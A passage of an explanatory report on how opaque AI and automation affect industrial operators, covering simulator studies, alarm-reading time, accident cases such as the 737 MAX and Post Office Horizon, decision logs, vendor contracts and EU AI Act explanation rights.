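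The participants with AI support also seemed to have less situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of the state of the process and where it is heading. They scored significantly lower than the other group when the researchers asked them questions during the scenarios, although both groups rated their own awareness about the same on a questionnaire after each scenario. The questions asked during the scenarios are probably the better guide, because a person who has lost track of the process may not realise it.

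Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system also reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Participants with AI support reported less frustration, while the other five parts of the workload questionnaire and its total showed no significant difference.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the experiment further. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, so acting sooner did not clearly prevent more harm. Eye-tracking showed that people with AI support looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer of the detailed process screens. That would account for the lower awareness. (The paper's abstract reports that awareness rose, but its results show lower scores.)

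Within the AI group, participants who found the suggestions easier to understand tended to have higher awareness. Better explanations might help operators maintain awareness, or people who already understood the plant better may also have understood the suggestions better. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because everyone in the group saw the same display. It also tested advice and explanation together, so most of the gain in speed could have come from the advice.

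*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of this control room with 92 participants. Participants with paper procedures and colour-coded alarm priorities rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, including those with AI support. Ratings are a weak substitute for measured performance, but a plant that has not prioritised its alarms may want to do so before adding AI support.

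Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using AI support when operators have too little time for the ordinary procedures, and encouraging them to work through the procedures when there is enough time. This seems sensible, but operators who rely on the system during the worst moments will then understand the plant least when the system might fail.

### How many seconds an operator has

An explanation also has to fit into the time between alarms. If an operator can give a share s of her time to alarms, receives n of them in ten minutes, and needs h seconds to handle each one, the time left for reading an explanation is

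600 × s ÷ n − h

Suppose an operator can spend half her time on alarms, and each takes 45 seconds to acknowledge, act on and confirm. She reads about four words a second.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds left to read about each | Words she could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | About 1,000 |
| 2 | 105 | About 400 |
| 5 | 15 | About 60 |
| 10 | None | None |

An operator who gets five alarms in ten minutes has time to read a couple of sentences of explanation, but one who gets ten in that time can't handle the alarms themselves. These rates and times are illustrative. A plant can get its own figures from its alarm log and compare its alarm rates with the targets in EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, two widely used guides to alarm systems.

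Daily averages can hide periods when alarms arrive too fast to read. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, which leaves plenty of time to read each one. But if half of them arrive during one bad hour, the operator gets 12 every ten minutes, when she most needs to know what is going on.

She may still have time for one explanation of the whole group of alarms. If a single failed valve set off all 12, reading 15 seconds of text about each would take three minutes, but one 15-second message naming the valve could replace them all. An early warning also gives her more time if it arrives before the other alarms. The coker assistant at Port Arthur reportedly gave about 12 minutes' notice. She can also learn what a chart means, and which conditions the model handles badly, in training rather than during an upset. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which explaining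 an AI's weaknesses improved performance at controlling a changing process.

Inspectors have even less time. The Siemens workers spent about five seconds on each board, enough to read 20 words if they did nothing else. A heatmap suits them partly because it requires no reading.

### Which method for which job

The table below gives a reasonable starting point for each job. The times are approximate, and the last column shows how much of the advice is based on tests with people.

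| Role and task | Time | What to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality inspector judging a photograph | 5 to 10 seconds | Heatmap of suspected defects beside a faultless reference; second look before approving a flagged part | Randomised experiment with factory workers for the heatmap; none for the second look |
| Packer following an instruction | Seconds | A better instruction, with no explanation | Large randomised trial in a warehouse |
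| Control-room operator in a flood of alarms | Seconds | One message naming the likely fault and the next step, plus prioritised alarms | Simulator study, mostly with students; faster actions but lower awareness |
| Control-room operator with an early warning | 5 to 15 minutes | Trend plots of the three or four most important sensors, with a note that the model only forecasts | Interviews with 14 operators; no test of decisions |
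| Maintenance technician deciding whether to open a machine | Hours | Readable scorecard, or feature attributions next to the raw readings; a record of what she found | No trial with technicians |
| Demand planner adjusting a forecast | Hours to days | List of what the forecast already includes | Online experiments, not with working planners |
| Store allocator reviewing many recommendations | Minutes each | Colleagues' involvement in testing the model; a recorded reason for each override | One field experiment that compared different models |
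| Process engineer looking for the cause of poor quality | Days to weeks | SHAP scores averaged over many batches, followed by an experiment on the line | Factory experiment with 24 wafers |

Counterfactual explanations are missing from the table because none of these studies tested them on operators. They might help the technician check whether a single doubtful sensor caused a warning.

### A trial that would settle the dispute

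The disagreement between supporters of explanations and those who would rather spend the money on testing is largely about facts, and a few plants could resolve much of it together. They would replay recorded incidents on a simulator, so that everyone knows afterwards what was really wrong and nobody is in danger. The participants would be working operators, whom the researchers would assign at random to one of four displays:

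- the sensor readings, with no AI
- the readings and the model's output
- the readings, the output and an explanation of it
- the readings, the output and a highlight on whichever reading is furthest from normal

The last display matters because it directs attention without explaining anything. Within each group, half the operators should find out after every case whether they were right, which would test Berger and colleagues' idea directly. Operators should have 15 seconds for some cases and ten minutes for others, and some explanations should be quicker to check than others.

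The trial would need many more wrong outputs than the five at Siemens. Suppose operators overrule 70% of wrong outputs without an explanation and 80% with one. A common rule for the number of cases per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, is

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 300 cases. Decisions by the same operator resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. If each operator sees 20 wrong outputs and their decisions are slightly correlated, at 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to 585 cases. That means about 30 operators per display, or 120 in all. The 20 wrong outputs should also differ from one another and sit among a much larger number of correct ones, or operators will learn to distrust everything.

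The main result should be the cost of each operator's decisions at the plant's own prices, with separate figures for wrong AI outputs the operator followed and correct ones the operator overruled. The researchers should also pause the simulator, ask operators to predict the pressure in five minutes, and compare their answers with the recording. Workload should carry less weight, because Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces. In a final session, everyone should work without the AI to test whether those who had relied on it had become worse at the job.

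If the explanation reduced costs more than the highlight did, plants would have good reason to pay for it. If it helped only operators who learned the outcomes, plants would need to introduce explanations and outcome feedback together. If operators did just as well with the model's output alone, plants would do better to spend the money on the model and its safeguards, at least for decisions like those in the trial.

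## How opacity leads to accidents and misplaced blame

Explanations that change little on an ordinary shift might still matter when a process goes badly wrong. Opacity contributes to an accident when somebody could have prevented the harm but didn't know what the automation was doing. It can do further harm afterwards if nobody can establish what happened and people blame whoever was closest.

Three well-documented cases are the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the UK Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers. None involved machine learning, but they are still useful evidence because an operator is in much the same position whether a neural network is too complex to follow or a manufacturer left a function out of the manual.

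### Alarms for the right action

When a model cuts a reactor's feed, the cut may be justified, or the model may be reacting to a failed sensor. Overriding a justified cut can make matters worse, but if all the readings on the operator's screen look normal, she can't tell from them whether the cut is justified. She needs another fact, for example that two thermometers disagree by 15 degrees.

Automation can also give people misleading signals. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose until the wings stalled. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever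 a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

The computer followed its rules throughout. A message that the warning had stopped because the angle was out of range might have helped, but keeping the warning on would have been simpler.

### Slow changes that good control hides

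Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft, warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a controller holds a reactor at 160°C by opening a cooling valve while deposits slowly clog the cooling pipes. The valve opens 1.5 percentage points further each week, going from 55% to fully open in 30 weeks. The temperature stays flat until the valve can open no further, then starts to climb. An operator watching only the temperature gets no warning, although a plot of the valve's position would have shown the problem months earlier. Bainbridge recommended that control systems also monitor unusual valve movements like these, and that they fail obviously.

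A learned model can also lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Suppose a maintenance model used to miss one failure in ten, and after a change of lubricant it misses three in ten. In a plant with ten failures a year, the expected number of misses rises from one to three. But the original model would have missed three or more in about 7% of years by chance, so three misses in one year don't prove that the model has become less accurate.

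A readable model drifts just as fast, but its users have a better chance of seeing why. If new motors draw more current, a technician with a scorecard will notice that every pump now gets the point for high current. With a black box, she sees only that the predicted risks have gone up. Neither model would help her spot a change of lubricant that no sensor measures. To detect that, the plant would have to compare predictions with what technicians find when they open the machines.

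### Skills that fade between emergencies

Bainbridge's best-known point is that supervising automation weakens the skills operators need when they have to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including taking over in an emergency. Operators' timing deteriorates because they no longer control the process by hand, and their knowledge of the plant becomes harder to recall. Yet they need more skill than before, because something is usually wrong when they take over. If they overcorrect and the process starts to swing, they may not know whether the fault or their own adjustments are causing the swings.

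The operator also starts without a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Watching more carefully is not a realistic remedy. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

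Opacity makes the supervisor's job harder still. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check them. She can't redo the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge argued for readable models 35 years before Rudin did, concluding that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

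A readable model would not preserve the operator's manual skills, though. To maintain those, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she accepted only a reliable automatic response, and said a plant without one should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also pointed out that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice. Few companies will find that spending easy to justify.

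### The Milford Haven refinery

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how a control valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it was full, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

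HSE found that the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process and that the number of alarms made the operators less effective. In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to read an explanation of each.

An explanation given to the operators could also have matched the control system's reasoning and still been wrong, because the system's data incorrectly showed that the valve was open.

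A better display might well have prevented the explosion. Liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, and a screen that compared the two flows would have contradicted the valve indicator while there was still time to stop the pumps. A separate level sensor that cut the feed when the vessel was nearly full would have been more dependable, because it would have worked whatever the operators believed. It also mattered that the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

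### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor on the fuselage showed too large an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

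MCAS was therefore opaque because of secrecy, not complexity. *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that a US House committee found Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly.

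On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta triggered MCAS, an automated system that pushes the aircraft's nose down. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the power to the motor that moves the tail. They did, and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power to the motor. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the fault still present. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

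Nine days after that crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered an expanded written procedure for such a fault. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced this fault. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, says the crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Data from the last 32 seconds suggest that the power was back on. The tail moved once more and the aircraft dived, killing 157 people.

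Better documentation would probably have improved the Lion Air crew's chances, because the crew on the previous flight survived once somebody told them what to do. But it is a limited remedy, since the Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches too late to prevent the crash.

A good explanation in the cockpit might have saved the crews the seconds they lost. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's controls, along with alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that the crews lacked tools to find the most effective response, and it called for diagnostic systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A single message saying that the left sensor had failed and that the software was lowering the nose as a result would have explained both the warnings and the plane's movement.

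Boeing's tests could not reveal this need because its engineers moved the tail in the simulator as MCAS would but left out the other alerts. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the airline crews did.

Independent protection would have removed the danger at its source. The aircraft's two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on one accident flight and about 59 on the other. Software that compares two sensors can't tell which is wrong, but it can be designed not to act when they differ that much. FAA (2022) lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues it reviewed before the aircraft returned to service. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* reports that the redesigned MCAS uses both sensors and activates only once. These limits work even if pilots misread a display. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading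 Room* adds that pilots now also get an alert when the sensors disagree.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the UK Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. If Horizon showed that a branch should have £30,000 in cash and the subpostmaster counted £28,000, the Post Office expected her to pay the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2019, the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

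Subpostmasters who suspected the software had almost no way to prove it was at fault. They could see the total but not the system's internal records, and many recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the data for the branch concerned.

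An explanation generated by Horizon would not have helped much, because it would have drawn on the same corrupted records. It would have accurately reflected what the system had recorded but still been wrong about the cash. Documentation of known bugs would have helped a great deal by giving defence lawyers specific faults to investigate. The nearest thing to independent protection would have been to check Horizon's totals against outside records, such as bank and delivery records, before anyone demanded payment. The Post Office also needed someone with the authority to suspend a disputed debt while an expert investigated.

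### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so operators had to infer it from the level in a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but argues that this account left out the people who designed the control room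 and the managers who ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

People can assign blame long before they know the technical facts. After a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, a local police chief suggested within days that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators described the software's failures two months later.

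The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, and the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If that is right, good records protect operators best when someone can read them quickly.

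Elish chose a handful of famous cases, mostly with American press coverage in mind, so the paper can't show how often blame is misplaced. The concept also can't settle how much blame is fair. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash listed the crew's handling of the aircraft as a contributing factor. In a remark reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they said trainers had already noticed the same weaknesses. A fair inquiry would ask what each person could see, how much time they had and whether they had the power to stop the process.

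An explanation can make the unfairness worse if it addresses only the first of those points. An operator facing a flood of alarms has no time to read a paragraph of reasons for each one, but the company can later produce the text and say it informed her.

### What investigators and buyers cannot see

Investigators could show how hard the Lion Air pilots had tried to counteract MCAS because the aircraft's recorder had stored the readings of both sensors and every movement of the tail. Many plants could not produce a comparable record. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that, after an incident, too many industrial organisations cannot determine what happened or why. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim.

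Retraining a model can also make it harder to determine who or what was at fault. Suppose a pump fails on Monday after the model gave no warning, and the vendor installs a retrained version on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an investigator enters Monday's readings into the new version and gets a warning. She can't tell whether the old model gave no warning or the operator overlooked one, and the operator can't prove that no warning appeared.

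Buyers often lack important information about a system even before anything goes wrong. An airline that bought a 737 MAX could not train its pilots for a function it had never heard of. A plant that licenses an AI model for its pumps may not know which machines the vendor tested it on or whether other customers have reported failures. A short trial at the plant would reveal little about rare failures.

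### How to read an absence of AI accidents

Lee says that factories, power grids and data centres are moving AI into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents for wind farms, batteries and mines. His warnings about AI are hypothetical scenarios in which a vendor disappears or nobody can find the cause of a failure. Hackers carried out the real attacks he describes, such as the one on renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025, so those attacks don't show whether opaque models cause accidents.

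A plant manager who has never heard of an accident caused by an opaque model can't conclude from this that such models are safe. The reason may be that few plants let a learned model control anything dangerous. If 50 plants did so for a year without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 6% a year under the 3/n rule, or one accident per plant every 17 years.

The other is that incidents happen but don't reach the public with the model's part in them attached. Suppose there are 20 in a year. If companies investigate half of them, have usable records of the model's output in a fifth of those, and publish half of the resulting findings, then

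20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

and the public hears of one. The other 19 may go down as valve faults or operator error, or not appear anywhere. These shares are invented, but opacity itself lowers one of them, because investigators who can't reconstruct a model's output will not name it as a cause. Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it is no evidence of hidden disasters either.

### Records, owners and contracts

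A decision log lets an investigator rebuild what happened. One entry for a pump warning might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and equipment | 14:32:05 on 6 March, pump 7 |
| Model | Version 3.2, in use since 4 March, with a stored copy |
| Inputs | The past hour's readings from five sensors |
| Output | Risk of 0.70, early warning |
| Screen | Warning and trend plot; no explanation displayed |
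| Response | Operator kept the pump running: "contractor knocked the vibration sensor" |
| Outcome | Technician found a loose sensor and a healthy bearing |

The readings for a model like this are easy to store, because five sensors that report once a minute produce only 7,200 a day. The stored copy of the model matters as much as the readings, because without it nobody can rerun the calculation. Operators and their representatives also need a right to see the entries that concern them, or the company may end up holding the only evidence against them, as the Post Office did.

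The last line of the log addresses drift only if somebody reads it. A company can name an owner for each model, who compares its warnings with the outcomes every month and decides whether to keep using it. The owner needs the power to switch the model off. Otherwise, she replaces the operator as the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had no power to prevent.

Operators need authority to override the model without having to justify themselves first, and enough practice to run the process afterwards. People often overrule models that are right, but a plant can limit the harm by reviewing the recorded reasons later and keeping the independent trip outside the operator's reach. Authority also helps little if operators don't know when to use it. The 737 MAX pilots could always switch off the motor that MCAS used, but the Lion Air crew on the second flight did not know that they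 needed to.

Buyers have the most leverage before they sign. A contract for an industrial model could give the buyer

- the vendor's test results, with the number of failures in the test and the conditions it covered
- notice of every new version, and the right to refuse it until the plant has tested it
- prompt warning of serious errors at other customers' sites
- the complete log in a format the buyer can read without the vendor's software
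- access for accident investigators, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary
- a way to keep operating if the vendor closes or withdraws the product.

The last item follows Lee's advice that companies should record which operations depend on AI, ask vendors for continuity commitments and stay able to run without the model. The right to be warned about errors at other customers' plants may be the most valuable, because a buyer may see one strange output a year and dismiss it, while the vendor sees the same error at 30 plants. Vendors will probably resist this right the hardest.

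### The incident data that would settle the matter

Accident reports alone can't show whether opacity causes harm, because they leave out the plants where nothing happened. Regulators or insurers would also need to know how many plants use learned models, for how many hours and for which tasks. For each incident or near miss, they would need the log entries, the type of model, what the operator could see and what independent protection was in place. Investigators could then judge whether an explanation, a better display or a separate safety trip would have prevented the incident. Two teams should judge this separately, because in hindsight it is easy to believe that any missing fact would have prevented it.

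The study would need a large but not unrealistic number of plants. Suppose plants with opaque models have a serious near miss once every ten years, and similar plants with readable models have one every 20 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 70 near misses in total, which would take roughly 95 plants of each kind reporting for five years. The plants should have similar equipment and protection, because a company careful enough to choose a readable model may be careful about other things too.

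The data should also include cases where someone caught the automation's mistake. Information helped in these cases, but they are seldom reported. The day before the crash, a Lion Air crew learned how to stop MCAS and landed safely in Jakarta, but the maintenance log did not mention how they had stopped it.

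## What law, standards and official guidance require

A buyer can ask for logs, test results and error warnings in a contract, but the vendor may refuse. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI systems sold or used in the EU, will require vendors to provide some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so may be unable to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Its examples are a hiring decision and an application for public benefits. The law also emphasises the people affected by decisions. It gives some of them a right to an explanation, while operators depend on information that the vendor gives their employer.

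### Information for the company and explanations for the person

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a vendor sells an AI model for pumps to a plant, the vendor is the provider, the plant is the deployer, and the control-room operator is neither.

*Article 13* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. A plant might learn from the instructions, for example, that its pump-monitoring model was trained on a single pump, that about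 60% of its warnings are genuine and that nobody has tested it with a different lubricant.

Article 13 mostly requires transparency, and it is unclear how much explanation it requires. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that a black box with no explanation tool complies if the plant knows how often the warnings are right and what to do about them. A lawyer who reads the article more strictly could reply that nobody can interpret a warning without some idea of what caused it. Under either reading, the provider does not have to use a readable model.

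Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the plant, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The plant must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for slow failures. The clogged cooling pipes described earlier took 30 weeks to use up the valve's travel, so a plant that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first four weeks.

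*Article 86* (European Commission) gives a person affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

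Suppose a warehouse picker loses her place on the better-paid night shift and asks why. An adequate answer might be that the software ranked 40 pickers by items per hour over the past four weeks, that she came 31st, and that the shift manager offered the 25 places strictly in that order. The company can give this answer without explanation software. If a neural network had instead predicted each picker's future performance, the company would need to find out which inputs affected her prediction, and a badly chosen attribution method could give her the wrong reason.

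The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in point 2, which are safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A customer whose water supply was cut off by such a system therefore cannot demand an explanation under Article 86, although an engineer at the water company will get information about the system through her employer under Article 13. Systems that allocate work or monitor workers come under point 4, so the right can apply to them.

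### When a system counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists particular uses, including critical infrastructure and employment. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

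In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One aim was to keep the term "safety component" from covering too much software. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Recital 7, in the law's explanatory preamble, excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, optimisation, convenience and similar purposes.

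The exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, under one of the new paragraphs of Article 6 reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This software has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave them with a cold house or a higher bill.

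The draft also treats predictive maintenance as a safety function when it detects worn parts whose failure could hurt people or damage property. A missed fault or a gradual loss of accuracy can count as a malfunction. Purely financial loss does not count as danger. A model that monitors a reactor's cooling pump is therefore much more likely to be a safety component than one that monitors a pump moving finished product into storage.

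Vendors have some control over the classification because they define the intended purpose. Under the draft, sales materials count as well as the manual, so a vendor that advertised explosion prevention in its brochure would find it hard to claim that the product was only for efficiency. Vendors have less control over the result of the test based on failure, because it depends on what would happen if the system went wrong.

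Adding a human approver does not usually help a vendor avoid the rules. The European Commission says in the Annex III part of its draft that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. A provider may claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed, and human involvement can help show this. But no exemption is available for profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. The draft also treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a company could not avoid the rules by separating a worker-scoring system from the software that assigns the tasks.

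These guidelines are not law and are already partly out of date. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, before the amendments, when machinery was still subject to the Act's main requirements. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, gives August 2027 as the legal deadline.

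### A right to explanation without a classification

The omnibus postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, but the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 has any effect yet.

If the picker lost her night shift in October 2026 and asked for an explanation under Article 86, she could point out that the omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* listed the right as starting on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change. Lawmakers could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it too.

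Her employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems. Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no warehouse system is legally high-risk until December 2027. She might answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

She would probably still lose because of the amended Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems put on the market or into use before the "date of application of Chapter III". The regulation applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Any software that affected her in October 2026 was in use before December 2027. The exemption covers the whole regulation, including the right to an explanation in Article 86. Whichever side is right about Article 6, that right very probably has no practical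 effect before 2 December 2027.

Her best remaining argument is that different parts of Chapter III start to apply on different dates, and one section has applied since August 2025. If that were the relevant date, newer systems would not be exempt. The argument seems unlikely to succeed, since the preamble links the exemption to the "relevant provisions", which are presumably the duties on high-risk systems.

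The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. Recital 39 extends it to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A warehouse could apparently install a system in 2029 without the new duties if the vendor had sold an identical one in November 2027. The recital does not address retraining. If retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design, few learned systems will stay exempt for long; otherwise, some workers may wait many years before they can use a right that is formally in force.

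### Explanations under data-protection and platform law

The picker may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, a form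 of counterfactual explanation, might be sufficient.

The word "actually" matters if a company uses post-hoc explanations, because these can include a reason the model did not use. A company that relies on such an explanation would be wise to test first whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

Under the ruling, vendors also cannot refuse a request just by calling their model confidential. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

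Because the decision must be solely automated, the picker may have no claim if the shift manager seriously reviewed the ranking and could change it. But in a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The picker may therefore still have a claim if the manager approves every ranking in a few seconds. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will help most when a person makes a real decision with AI advice.

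The EU's Platform Work Directive gives a broader right to an explanation to people who work through platforms, such as delivery apps, that use automated systems to organise work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and must explain decisions that these systems take or support. Workers can request a human review, and the platform must give written reasons when it suspends an account or refuses payment. A courier can therefore demand an explanation in situations where an ordinary warehouse employee cannot, even if similar software assigns their work.

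### The dispute over machinery

The official reason for the omnibus is that companies faced obligations before they had the means to meet them. Companies that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. Recital 2 of the omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

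Machinery makers also complained that they might have to prove the same thing under two laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which covers machine safety and starts to apply in January 2027. The omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

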